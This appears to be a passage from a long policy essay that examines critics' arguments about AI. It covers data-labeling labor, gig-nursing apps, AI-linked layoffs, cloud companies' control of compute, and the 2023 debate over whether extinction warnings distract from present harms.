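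TIME published the best-known account in January 2023. OpenAI had sent passages of text to the outsourcing company Sama to train a filter for ChatGPT. Sama's workers in Kenya read and labeled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. Workers told TIME that the material had scarred them and that they got too little counseling. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and could see therapists at any time.

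The communications workers' union CWA says in a report that American data workers face similar conditions, and describes a "race to the bottom" across rich and poor countries. The union wants to recruit these workers, so it has a reason to stress how badly off they are. Defenders of outsourcing point out that such jobs may pay better than local alternatives, which can be true even when the work endangers mental health. By 2025 AI companies were also hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers at professional rates to write and grade training examples.

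The argument about data work is unusual because it depends on AI having limits. A company that still pays people to label examples depends on them, and they might bargain for more if they could find each other. Subcontracting makes bargaining hard. The Kenyan workers were employees of Sama, so OpenAI could leave their pay to Sama.

### Software as the boss

In its 2019 report, AI Now argued that software for hiring, scheduling and setting pay was increasing the "power asymmetry between workers and employers," as VICE reported at the time. A manager knows roughly what everyone on the team earns and how fast they work. The software gives the employer this information for every worker in every branch, minute by minute, while each worker sees only their own screen. Workers who don't know how the company calculated their pay can hardly argue that it is too low.

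Gig nursing is the institute's most detailed recent case. Wells, Pinto and Ustek Spilda described in April 2026 how staffing apps had brought Uber's business model and lobbying methods to American hospitals. On one of these apps, Clipboard Health, nurses can bid for a shift by naming the wage they would accept, and the lowest bid wins, according to Fortune (2026). The apps also track performance. Wells, Pinto and Ustek Spilda warn of "surveillance wages," which depend largely on what the company knows about a worker. For example, a company could infer that a nurse who has taken every low-paid shift for a month probably needs the money.

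In June 2026 one of the authors, Wells, told a House subcommittee that when an app treats nurses as independent contractors, it shifts many of the business's costs and risks onto them (Wells 2026). According to other testimony, on the website of the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, an app can pay two nurses differently for the same hour in the same hospital. That testimony also cites an OECD survey in which 90 percent of American employers reported some algorithmic management. The figure is less alarming than it looks, because the term covers everything from shift planners to software that disciplines workers.

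An auction that awards a shift to the lowest bidder doesn't require AI. Most of the nurses' problems come from their legal status and from not knowing what others earn, and the app would harm them nearly as much if it ran on a spreadsheet. This arguably makes it a poor example of the dangers of AI. The critics would probably agree but say they oppose the employer's power, which better software increases.

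Workplace AI also has benefits. Some nurses like choosing their own hours, and a computer may assign weekend shifts more fairly than a supervisor who has favorites. Witnesses at a House hearing in April 2026 argued that AI can improve productivity and job quality if employers use it responsibly (Nimitz Tech, 2026). The best evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents. Agents with an AI assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and beginners gained the most.

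This evidence shows that AI at work isn't always bad for workers. It doesn't show who gets the gains, since an agent can solve 15 percent more problems for the same pay. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, based on interviews with workers, concludes that AI's effect on a job depends on the decisions of executives and managers, and also on regulation and how much influence workers have. The critics have argued much the same since 2019.

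### A threat that works without the technology

An employer can also profit from AI without installing it. Suppose an insurance company tells its claims staff during pay talks that a chatbot could soon handle half their cases. The staff cannot test this claim, and they settle for a smaller raise than they wanted. Even if the chatbot later turns out to invent policy terms, the company still has the cheaper contract.

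Aiha Nguyen and Alexandra Mateescu of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, have argued that companies now use automation as a threat against workers, and that AI especially devalues caregiving and other jobs that women have traditionally done. In a 2026 primer, Data & Society argued that labor is central to AI and that policymakers shouldn't treat it as a side effect.

A company may cut a job's pay by relabeling it. In a conversation with the AI Now Institute, Whittaker imagined a writer who becomes "an editor of regurgitated ChatGPT." Hollywood's screenwriters had the same fear, because studios pay less for rewriting a script than for an original one. A studio could have a chatbot produce a poor first draft, then hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Under the 2023 contract that ended the writers' 148-day strike, a chatbot's text doesn't count as source material, so studios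 can't do this. The writers won because they had a strong union, which most people whose employers mention AI in pay talks lack.

Companies also claim that AI can replace workers before they can know whether the software is good enough. In 2024 the Swedish payments firm Klarna announced that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. This is only one firm, and the software has since improved, so the example doesn't show that AI performs poorly in general. There is little systematic evidence on how often employers threaten to replace workers with AI or how much the threat lowers pay.

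### What the job figures can show

AI may be replacing workers as well as weakening their position, but it is hard to tell from the figures. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month.

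The count can be too low or too high. It includes a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason, so it misses every business that stopped hiring instead. But a company with falling sales may blame AI for its layoffs because it would rather tell investors that it is modernizing. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a similar tally, recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI's usefulness did not fall that sharply in five months, so the tally probably depends as much on when large companies restructure and how they explain it as on what the software can do.

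Employment figures can capture some of the hiring that never happened, but not why. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than expected. Lichtenberg reports that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. Replacement by AI could explain both patterns, but so could a slump that hit the same industries, or the same young people, for other reasons. For example, interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic.

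Some evidence points away from replacement. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cautions that proof of productivity gains is scarce and mentions a workplace analytics company's finding that people who use AI at work work 90 minutes more a day than people who don't, though busy people may be more likely to try AI. Even the critics' own specialists lack data. According to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, Wells told Business Insider in August 2026 that the displacement of human drivers by robotaxis was difficult to measure.

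The numbers may not stay small. Goldman thinks AI could eventually displace one worker in 11, and that companies tend to save such layoffs for recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Companies can also cut jobs to fund AI, even if AI does none of the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks the layoffs, said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" is going to AI. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centers has moved their wages to its AI suppliers, even if the data centers turn out to be a waste.

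The critics' labor argument therefore doesn't depend on how the dispute over displacement ends. Like the surveillance argument, it requires only that systems be useful enough for a company or agency to deploy, a standard that even a flawed system can meet. New York City put a chatbot on its website to advise businesses, and in 2024 The Markup found it telling employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Better software would not have made that mistake, but it would also let an app estimate more precisely the lowest pay a nurse will accept.

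## From 2021: control of computing power, data and distribution

Most companies that sell staffing apps or surveillance software rent the computers their products run on, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. From 2021 the critics paid more attention to these cloud providers. That year several members of the AI Now Institute went to advise the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. They left around the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and then argued that a company that owns what every AI developer needs can set terms for all of them. The easy-alignment argument also assumes that few people control AI, but if the former advisers are right, this is true even if AI is neither very capable nor obedient.

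### From chips to customers

A startup that wants to sell dentists an AI assistant for answering the phone and booking appointments needs chips that can do huge numbers of calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of these, and developers program them with its CUDA software, which works only on Nvidia's chips, so changing supplier can mean rewriting code. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design AI chips too, but customers could use those chips only by renting them from the company that designed them, according to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

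The startup will probably rent its chips anyway, because it can't afford a data center. The same three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the cloud computing market, according to The Nation (2025). When AI chips ran short in 2023, some developers waited months for them. In an internal document that FTC staff later read, one cloud company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of startups that were unable to commit to long contracts.

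A developer that wants to build its own model also needs training data. FTC staff estimated that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on text equivalent to roughly 112 million novels. Much of this kind of text is on the public web, but companies with large platforms also have their users' posts and photographs. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, said in April 2024 that training a model cost close to $1 billion and would cost $5 to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A startup will therefore license another developer's model, perhaps from a cloud company's online catalog.

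Finally, it has to reach dentists. Microsoft can add an assistant to office software that many of them already use, and Google can put one in its search engine.

Owning one layer gives a company leverage over the next. A cloud company can reserve scarce chips for a developer it has invested in, or make its own model the easiest choice for businesses that already rent its computers. AI Now's report *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) gives an example involving data. Microsoft licenses search results from Bing to other companies. It was also OpenAI's largest investor, and it threatened to restrict access for customers who were developing potential competitors to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

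### An investment that comes back

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in exchange for shares without voting rights, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Under these terms, Anthropic will pay Amazon at least as much as it receives, and Amazon will keep the shares.

The shares aren't free, because Amazon has to build and power the data centers. But if a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 65 cents to provide, it ends up paying about $2.6 billion for a stake priced at $4 billion. It also gains a large customer and a popular model to sell to other customers. FTC staff call this arrangement "circular spending" and wrote that cloud companies may use it to limit their potential losses on the investment. One cloud company wrote that it could rent the same computers to others or use them itself if its AI partner ran out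 of money.

Anthropic benefited too, receiving money, computing power and a place in Amazon's catalog, where businesses could easily buy its models. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion, and Anthropic said it would use Amazon's chips to train future models. This probably makes it harder for Anthropic to leave Amazon, because its engineers would have to adapt their code again for another company's chips.

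By January 2025 the companies had made three such partnerships, on these publicly reported terms:

| Partnership | Investment | Promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised Google more than Google had invested. One cloud company claimed publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but the internal documents suggest that several companies considered the two together. One of them listed the cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership.

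FTC staff obtained these documents through compulsory orders, so the evidence about the contracts is strong, but there is much weaker evidence that they harm competition. The staff wrote that the partnerships "could" raise the cost of switching clouds or leave other developers without enough computing power, but they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They had not collected the information from rivals and customers that they would have needed to measure the harm. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, went further in the press release, saying that such partnerships can "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs." The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair within days. British regulators looked into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and closed both cases.

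### "The house always wins"

Kak and Myers West, who run AI Now, argued in 2023 that the biggest technology companies had advantages in data and computing. They said the companies also had a political advantage, because US policymakers had begun to treat their success as America's success against China. They called AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech."

Two years later, AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*, claimed that these companies would profit however the AI market developed. If computing power stays scarce, the companies that own it can charge a lot. If it becomes cheap, people will use more of it, and it will cost less to add AI to search engines, office software and phones. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need far less computing power than its rivals, Nvidia's shares fell nearly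 17 percent in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. AI Now took this as evidence that investors expected cheap AI to help the companies that already had the customers. Even if demand collapsed, it argued, cloud companies could use many of the data centers for other work and leave electricity customers to pay part of the bill.

A theory in which the same companies win whatever happens is hard to test, but the AI Now Institute also made claims that are easier to check. In mid-2025 it wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon." That was too strong, because its own chapter on the market describes how Meta can use AI to produce and improve advertisements at little extra cost, which earns money for Meta and its advertisers.

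The claim that AI developers depend on the cloud companies has held up better. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, compared with the $4 billion it had promised to spend with Amazon two years earlier.

The big developers are no longer tied to one cloud. Under an agreement of October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's other computing contracts. Anthropic now rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer with three suppliers can bargain between them, which weakens the worry about exclusive deals. But the market is still almost as concentrated, because much of the money goes to the same three companies. AI Now described this change in 2025 as a move from exclusivity to "mutual dependence."

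AI Now put big technology companies' spending on data centers at more than $180 billion in 2024, and four of them planned to spend about $300 billion in 2025. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an anti-monopoly group, gives a projection of $700 billion in 2026 for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together (ILSR 2026). That figure covers all their capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, though much of it is for AI. AI Now also cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that the largest cloud companies will host 60 to 65 percent of all AI computing by 2030.

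Few newcomers can afford to compete on this scale. AI Now says that a 100-megawatt data center costs up to $1.4 billion to build. But a newcomer with a rich enough founder can still enter the market. Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, founded xAI in 2023, and the company opened a very large data center in Memphis the next year.

ChatGPT is better evidence against AI Now's claim about distribution. It gained hundreds of millions of users through a website and an app, even though Google could show its own chatbot to everyone who used its search engine. OpenAI evidently doesn't think a website and an app are enough, because in 2025 one of its executives testified that it would be interested in buying Google's browser, Chrome, if Google were forced to sell it.

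### Do open models change this?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in November 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued against the hope that freely downloadable models could spread control of AI widely. The hope arises because many developers let anyone download their models, and a startup that can get a good model for free doesn't have to accept OpenAI's or Google's terms.

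They pointed out that companies use "open" loosely. Meta called its Llama models open source, but very large competitors needed Meta's permission to use them. The Open Source Initiative, which sets the usual standard for software, published a definition for AI in October 2024, and Llama did not meet it. The definition requires developers to release the code, the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and information about the data, and to let people use the system for any purpose, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain.

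Widder, Whittaker and West argue mainly that somebody who downloads even an open model still needs expensive computers to run it and far more of them to train a successor. That person also needs data, people to label it and a way to reach customers. Most developers use free software tools that came from Meta or Google. Openness can even strengthen the company that releases a model, because outsiders improve the model for free and build products that fit the company's other systems.

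But downloadable models have improved greatly. The DeepSeek model that made Nvidia's share price fall was free to download, and AI Now itself described it as comparable to OpenAI's latest release at the time. Other Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, have published strong models. In 2025, AI Now reported a growing consensus that models were becoming a commodity, which many suppliers can offer at a low price.

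If the dental startup downloads one of these models, no developer can raise the model's price, withdraw it or change how it behaves. The startup can also move the model from one cloud to another, or buy its own machines if it grows, and it doesn't need the best model to book appointments. In 2023 Kak and Myers West said that the largest technology companies still largely controlled large models because of the resources the models required. That no longer describes the models themselves well.

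The critics can reply that the startup probably still rents its computers from Amazon, and that cloud companies make some of the best downloadable models or invest in the firms that do. Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, publishes the Qwen models and owns a stake in Moonshot. Cloud companies can afford to give models away because people who run them need computing. The critics are therefore probably right that open models leave most of the computing in a few hands, but wrong if they conclude that openness changes little for the user.

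### From market share to political power

The critics often take for granted that AI companies' market share gives them political power. This needs a further argument, since a supermarket chain can dominate the grocery trade without controlling parliament. Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom*, for example, says the data center market "has captured governments and lawmakers."

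*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, a 2026 FAccT paper by Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, draws on economic sociology to explain how AI companies might protect their dominance. Economic sociologists have found that dominant companies can do this by persuading governments to drop regulations, pay subsidies or write rules that are too expensive for new competitors to follow. The theory is plausible and fits the history of many industries, but it does not show how often AI companies succeed.

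Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and OpenAI less than $2 million, but spending is poor evidence that lobbying succeeded. AI Now has stronger evidence from Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. In January 2025 lawmakers from both parties proposed several bills on the centers' costs, transparency and environmental effects. A political action committee linked to the industry's lobby group gave state lawmakers more than $100,000. Only one bill passed, and the governor vetoed it, though it would merely have allowed assessments of a data center's effects on water and farmland. The donations may have helped defeat the bills, but lawmakers had another reason to protect the industry, which pays a large share of local taxes in some counties.

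Governments also depend on these companies' services. California awarded contracts worth nearly $236 million to five vendors to overhaul its unemployment system. Smaller vendors of this kind usually rent computing power from a big cloud company, so Microsoft or Amazon can become essential to a public service without winning the contract. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute argued in 2026 that Europe's attempts to build its own AI industry were tied to the same three American cloud companies.

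A supplier that a government can't easily replace could demand a great deal, but there are few known cases of a cloud company threatening to cut off a government to get a law changed. Microsoft showed that a supplier can withdraw services from a government in 2025, when it cut off some of those used by an Israeli intelligence unit over how the unit used them. The dependence may also give power to the US government, and to the president in particular. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but many European officials concluded that Washington could use American companies against them.

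### Bargaining over data centers

The link between money and policy is clearest where companies want to build data centers. In 2019 Indiana exempted the centers from sales tax, including the tax on electricity, for up to 50 years. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt center would pay $492.6 million a year for power. At Indiana's 7 percent rate, the state would lose about $34 million a year in tax on that power, or $1.7 billion over 50 years. By 2025 at least 32 states offered similar tax breaks.

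AI Now says companies get these deals by threatening to build elsewhere. Meta's $10 billion project in Louisiana was reportedly a "non-starter" without a tax exemption. But the Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites told the New York Times that he couldn't think of one decision that tax incentives had settled. If he is right, many states are paying for data centers they would have got anyway. AI Now also thinks states have more bargaining power than they use, because few places offer the right combination of cost, climate and safety from natural disasters.

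Companies can also shift costs to other electricity customers. A utility that builds a power line for a data center may recover part of the cost from households, and regulators often approve special contracts whose important terms are secret. AI Now attributes a 37 percent rise in Georgia's electricity bills to data centers, but much of that increase paid for fuel and for two nuclear reactors that went billions of dollars over budget.

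Some local governments have begun to use the power that AI Now says officials neglect. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a huge data center complex that news reports linked to Amazon. Residents had objected to the water and electricity it would use in a desert city. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits.

ILSR wrote in May 2026 that opposition to data centers was widespread across the country and reflected a frustration deeper than dislike of a large building nearby. Tucson's decision doesn't show whether that is true, because people worried only about noise and people who want to break up Amazon would have opposed the same project. But it is some evidence against the idea that the industry has captured government at every level. The companies have done much better with state legislatures and in Washington than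 with people who live near their projects.

### What the critics would do

Some proposals would stop one company from owning several layers. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Supply Chain* describes a plan to block mergers that strengthen the biggest companies' hold on AI and to bar a cloud company from also controlling the AI products that run on its computers. The plan assumes that a company in both businesses will favor its own products, and that the harm outweighs the benefits, such as the cheap computing that developers get from cloud companies that invest in them. FTC staff showed that cloud companies have the opportunity to favor their own products but did not measure the harm. Merger rules also miss deals that aren't mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired the head of the startup Inflection and most of its staff, and licensed its technology without buying the company.

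The same plan would regulate cloud computing as a public utility, which makes sense if computing is like the electricity grid, where competition works badly. But computing is less clearly a monopoly than a power line, since several companies can serve the same customer. By AI Now's own account, regulators let utilities make secret deals with big customers, and they might let cloud companies do the same.

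Kak and Myers West wanted strict limits on the personal data companies may collect, partly because they saw data as a source of market power. Such limits would protect privacy even if data did not give companies market power, but they would do less to help a new developer compete, because chatbots learn mostly from public text. Kak and Myers West also warned that a badly designed privacy rule can help a company like Google, which collects so much data directly from its own users.

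AI Now also supported breaking up Google, arguing that its control of search and Chrome keeps AI competitors from reaching customers. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with its search engine. AI Now replied that the court had not properly examined the wider AI market. Two months later the FTC lost a separate monopoly case against Meta, a case AI Now had listed among that year's legal victories.

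All these remedies need a government willing to confront the companies. Vertesi and colleagues think technology oligarchs are already rebuilding the American state in their own image. If they are right, federal antitrust law is unlikely to stop the oligarchs. Towns can act without the federal government, but a company that loses a vote in one county may get its permit in the next. Local refusal works best when good sites are scarce or when neighboring states stop outbidding each other.

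## 2023: the extinction statements and the charge of distraction

In the spring of 2023, while Kak and Myers West were making their case against the cloud companies, public debate about AI turned to the risk of human extinction. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, but no major lab paused.

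The letter opened by warning of the "profound risks" of AI with "human-competitive intelligence," and a footnote to that sentence cited *Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper behind Gebru's departure from Google. The paper had argued that language models do not understand language at all, so it was an odd source to cite for a claim about human-competitive intelligence.

Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter within days. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They said the signers had ignored three harms: companies exploit workers and take people's data to make products that enrich a few firms; synthetic text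 and images are spreading everywhere, repeating old prejudices and making it harder to know what is true; and power is concentrating in a few hands, worsening inequality.

This criticism was partly unfair. The signers had asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and "automate away all the jobs," and had written that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." They also wanted new regulators and liability for harm. But they did not mention the people who label training data, and executives' power troubled them mainly because executives could use it to build minds that might replace everyone. Gebru and her co-authors thought such minds were imaginary and worried instead about the power executives already had.

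They also distrusted the people behind the letter. Mitchell said its priorities benefit the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, signed the letter and founded xAI the same year.

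On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) began "Top AI Scientists Warn," and the text named the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio before any executive. Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) called the signers "a group of industry leaders." Both descriptions were accurate, and the critics reacted mostly to the second. The statement proposed no policy, so executives could sign it and keep building AI.

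Whittaker called the fear a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. The editors of Nature wrote in June that the specter of an all-powerful machine benefits tech firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Price later replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

Some executives also called extinction talk a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, alongside Gebru. If extinction talk reliably helped the industry, Clegg and Gomez would have had little reason to object to it. Companies' interests probably differ. Meta gave its models away, so a licensing system for powerful models could have hurt it more than OpenAI, which kept its models on its own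 servers.

### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Two days earlier, more than 100 organizations told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter that the summit was a missed opportunity, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and the Alan Turing Institute signed it, according to British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*.

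In the passage that UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions, published, the organizations called the summit a "closed-door event, overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced systems. They added that the companies building those systems were now trying to shape the rules. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that working people were excluded from the discussions, even though AI already affects "how we're hired and who gets fired" (full remark in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*).

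Three of the summit's four discussions of risk dealt with subjects close to extinction risk, such as misuse and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers had explained beforehand that they did not mean to belittle bias or job losses, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. This argument has some merit, since a pathogen designed with AI would cross borders, unlike a biased benefits system in Leeds. But it doesn't explain why the unions were absent. Much of the letter was about who was invited, and the TUC would have made nearly the same complaint about a summit on hiring software with the same guest list.

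### Does extinction talk change what the public worries about?

The distraction charge can mean that the public gives present harms less attention, that the people working on those harms get less money, or that governments do less to regulate the harms. Any of these could be true without the others, and hardly anyone who made the charge in 2023 offered evidence for any of them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly split participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Another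 read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to resemble those of the New York Times.

All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. If extinction stories distract people, participants who had just read them should have rated the present harms lower than the control group did.

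The catastrophe headlines mostly did not distract people from present harms. They raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. In February they also raised the rating for present harms, by 0.18 points. People in every group thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

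One result went the other way: in the May experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and the drop then fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. They asked the question again in June with 4,800 people and found no drop. That is fairly good evidence that the May result was a fluke, although half of the May participants were British and all of the June ones were American.

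The experiments are large and careful, but they test a narrow kind of distraction. People can rate two dangers highly at once because they don't have to give anything up to do so. The control group saw no headlines, so the catastrophe headlines didn't displace other news. But an editor with room for one AI story on the front page has to choose, and readers can't worry about a faulty welfare system they haven't heard of. The experiments also can't show what a year of catastrophe coverage might do.

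Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release than in the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is less careful, citing the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, describes their scope more accurately. It treats them as evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted, but lists institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

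### Searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's late-2023 comparison of policy, online interest and funding before and after that spring's warnings. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction than to the critics, but set out to test the charge of distraction, which the two sides had been asserting or denying without evidence.

The search figures start from the months between the launch of ChatGPT and the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023, and compare them with the months after it. The units are standard deviations, which measure each topic against the usual size of its own ups and downs:

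| Google searches for | Change after the burst of coverage |
|---|---|
| Copyright | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | +1.0 |
| AI Now Institute | +0.9 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.6 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.1 |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 |

Interest in most of these topics held steady or grew. But ChatGPT made people curious about AI in general, so searches for algorithmic bias might have grown more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald tried to correct for this with a statistical model that separated general interest in AI from interest in extinction. Most of the effects were then too small to distinguish from zero. Extinction coverage appeared to slightly reduce searches for copyright and to increase searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organization.

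Grunewald rightly called this weak evidence. By the model's estimate, interest in extinction also slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, which makes little sense. People may also search for a critic for reasons unrelated to the critic's own subject. Bender and Whittaker both gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the warnings, probably in part because reporters writing about extinction need someone who disagrees. That made them better known, but it did not necessarily inform anyone about their own subjects, such as data labelers in Kenya.

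The Ford Foundation increased its grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, from $1 million over three years in 2021 to $1.1 million over two in August 2023, or from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League grew from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. On November 1, the day the British summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and the public interest. The timing suggests that talk of extinction may even have helped raise some of this money.

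A foundation can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the extinction statement. Ford and the MacArthur Foundation, the other donor in the comparison, had also supported the critics for years and were unlikely to stop because of a letter from Silicon Valley. Much of the money for extinction research comes from donors who have long been interested in that subject and would probably not have paid for audits of hiring software.

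Public spending is a better place to look for distraction, because one budget has to cover both extinction risk and present harms. In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a task force on the most advanced AI models. The task force became the AI Safety Institute that November. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is about the closest the public record comes to what the critics predicted. But by then ministers were talking more about cyberattacks and crime than about extinction, and nobody knows whether the £100 million would otherwise have funded work on bias or something unrelated to AI.

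### Bills, orders and the time of legislators

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, the same day as the civil society letter to Sunak. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Buolamwini, who had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive." President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

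Swoboda and colleagues also cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They take this as a sign that politicians attend to present harms and can reject proposals about future ones.

Newsom nearly reversed this pattern a year later. In September 2025 he signed a law that makes the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and in October he vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Like the 2024 example, these decisions are poor evidence about the charge of distraction, although they appear to support it. Business groups had lobbied hard against the workplace bill and would have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

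Laws can also cover both subjects. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates hiring software and bans some uses of face recognition. Legislators kept the rules on hiring when they added duties for the most powerful general models late in the drafting, after ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute has itself moved toward combining the two subjects. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for policies against both present and future harms, and in its March 2026 declaration it warned about "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions."

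But bills and orders show only what governments produced, and distraction may occur earlier. A senator's staff can prepare for only so many hearings. If they spend the spring learning about runaway AI, they may never get to the wages of gig nurses, and that omission won't appear in any voting record. Neither the survey experiments nor Grunewald's comparison measured how legislators spent their time. Researchers could measure it by counting the hearing hours and witnesses for each subject before and after May 2023, and comparing legislatures where the warnings got more coverage with those where they got less.

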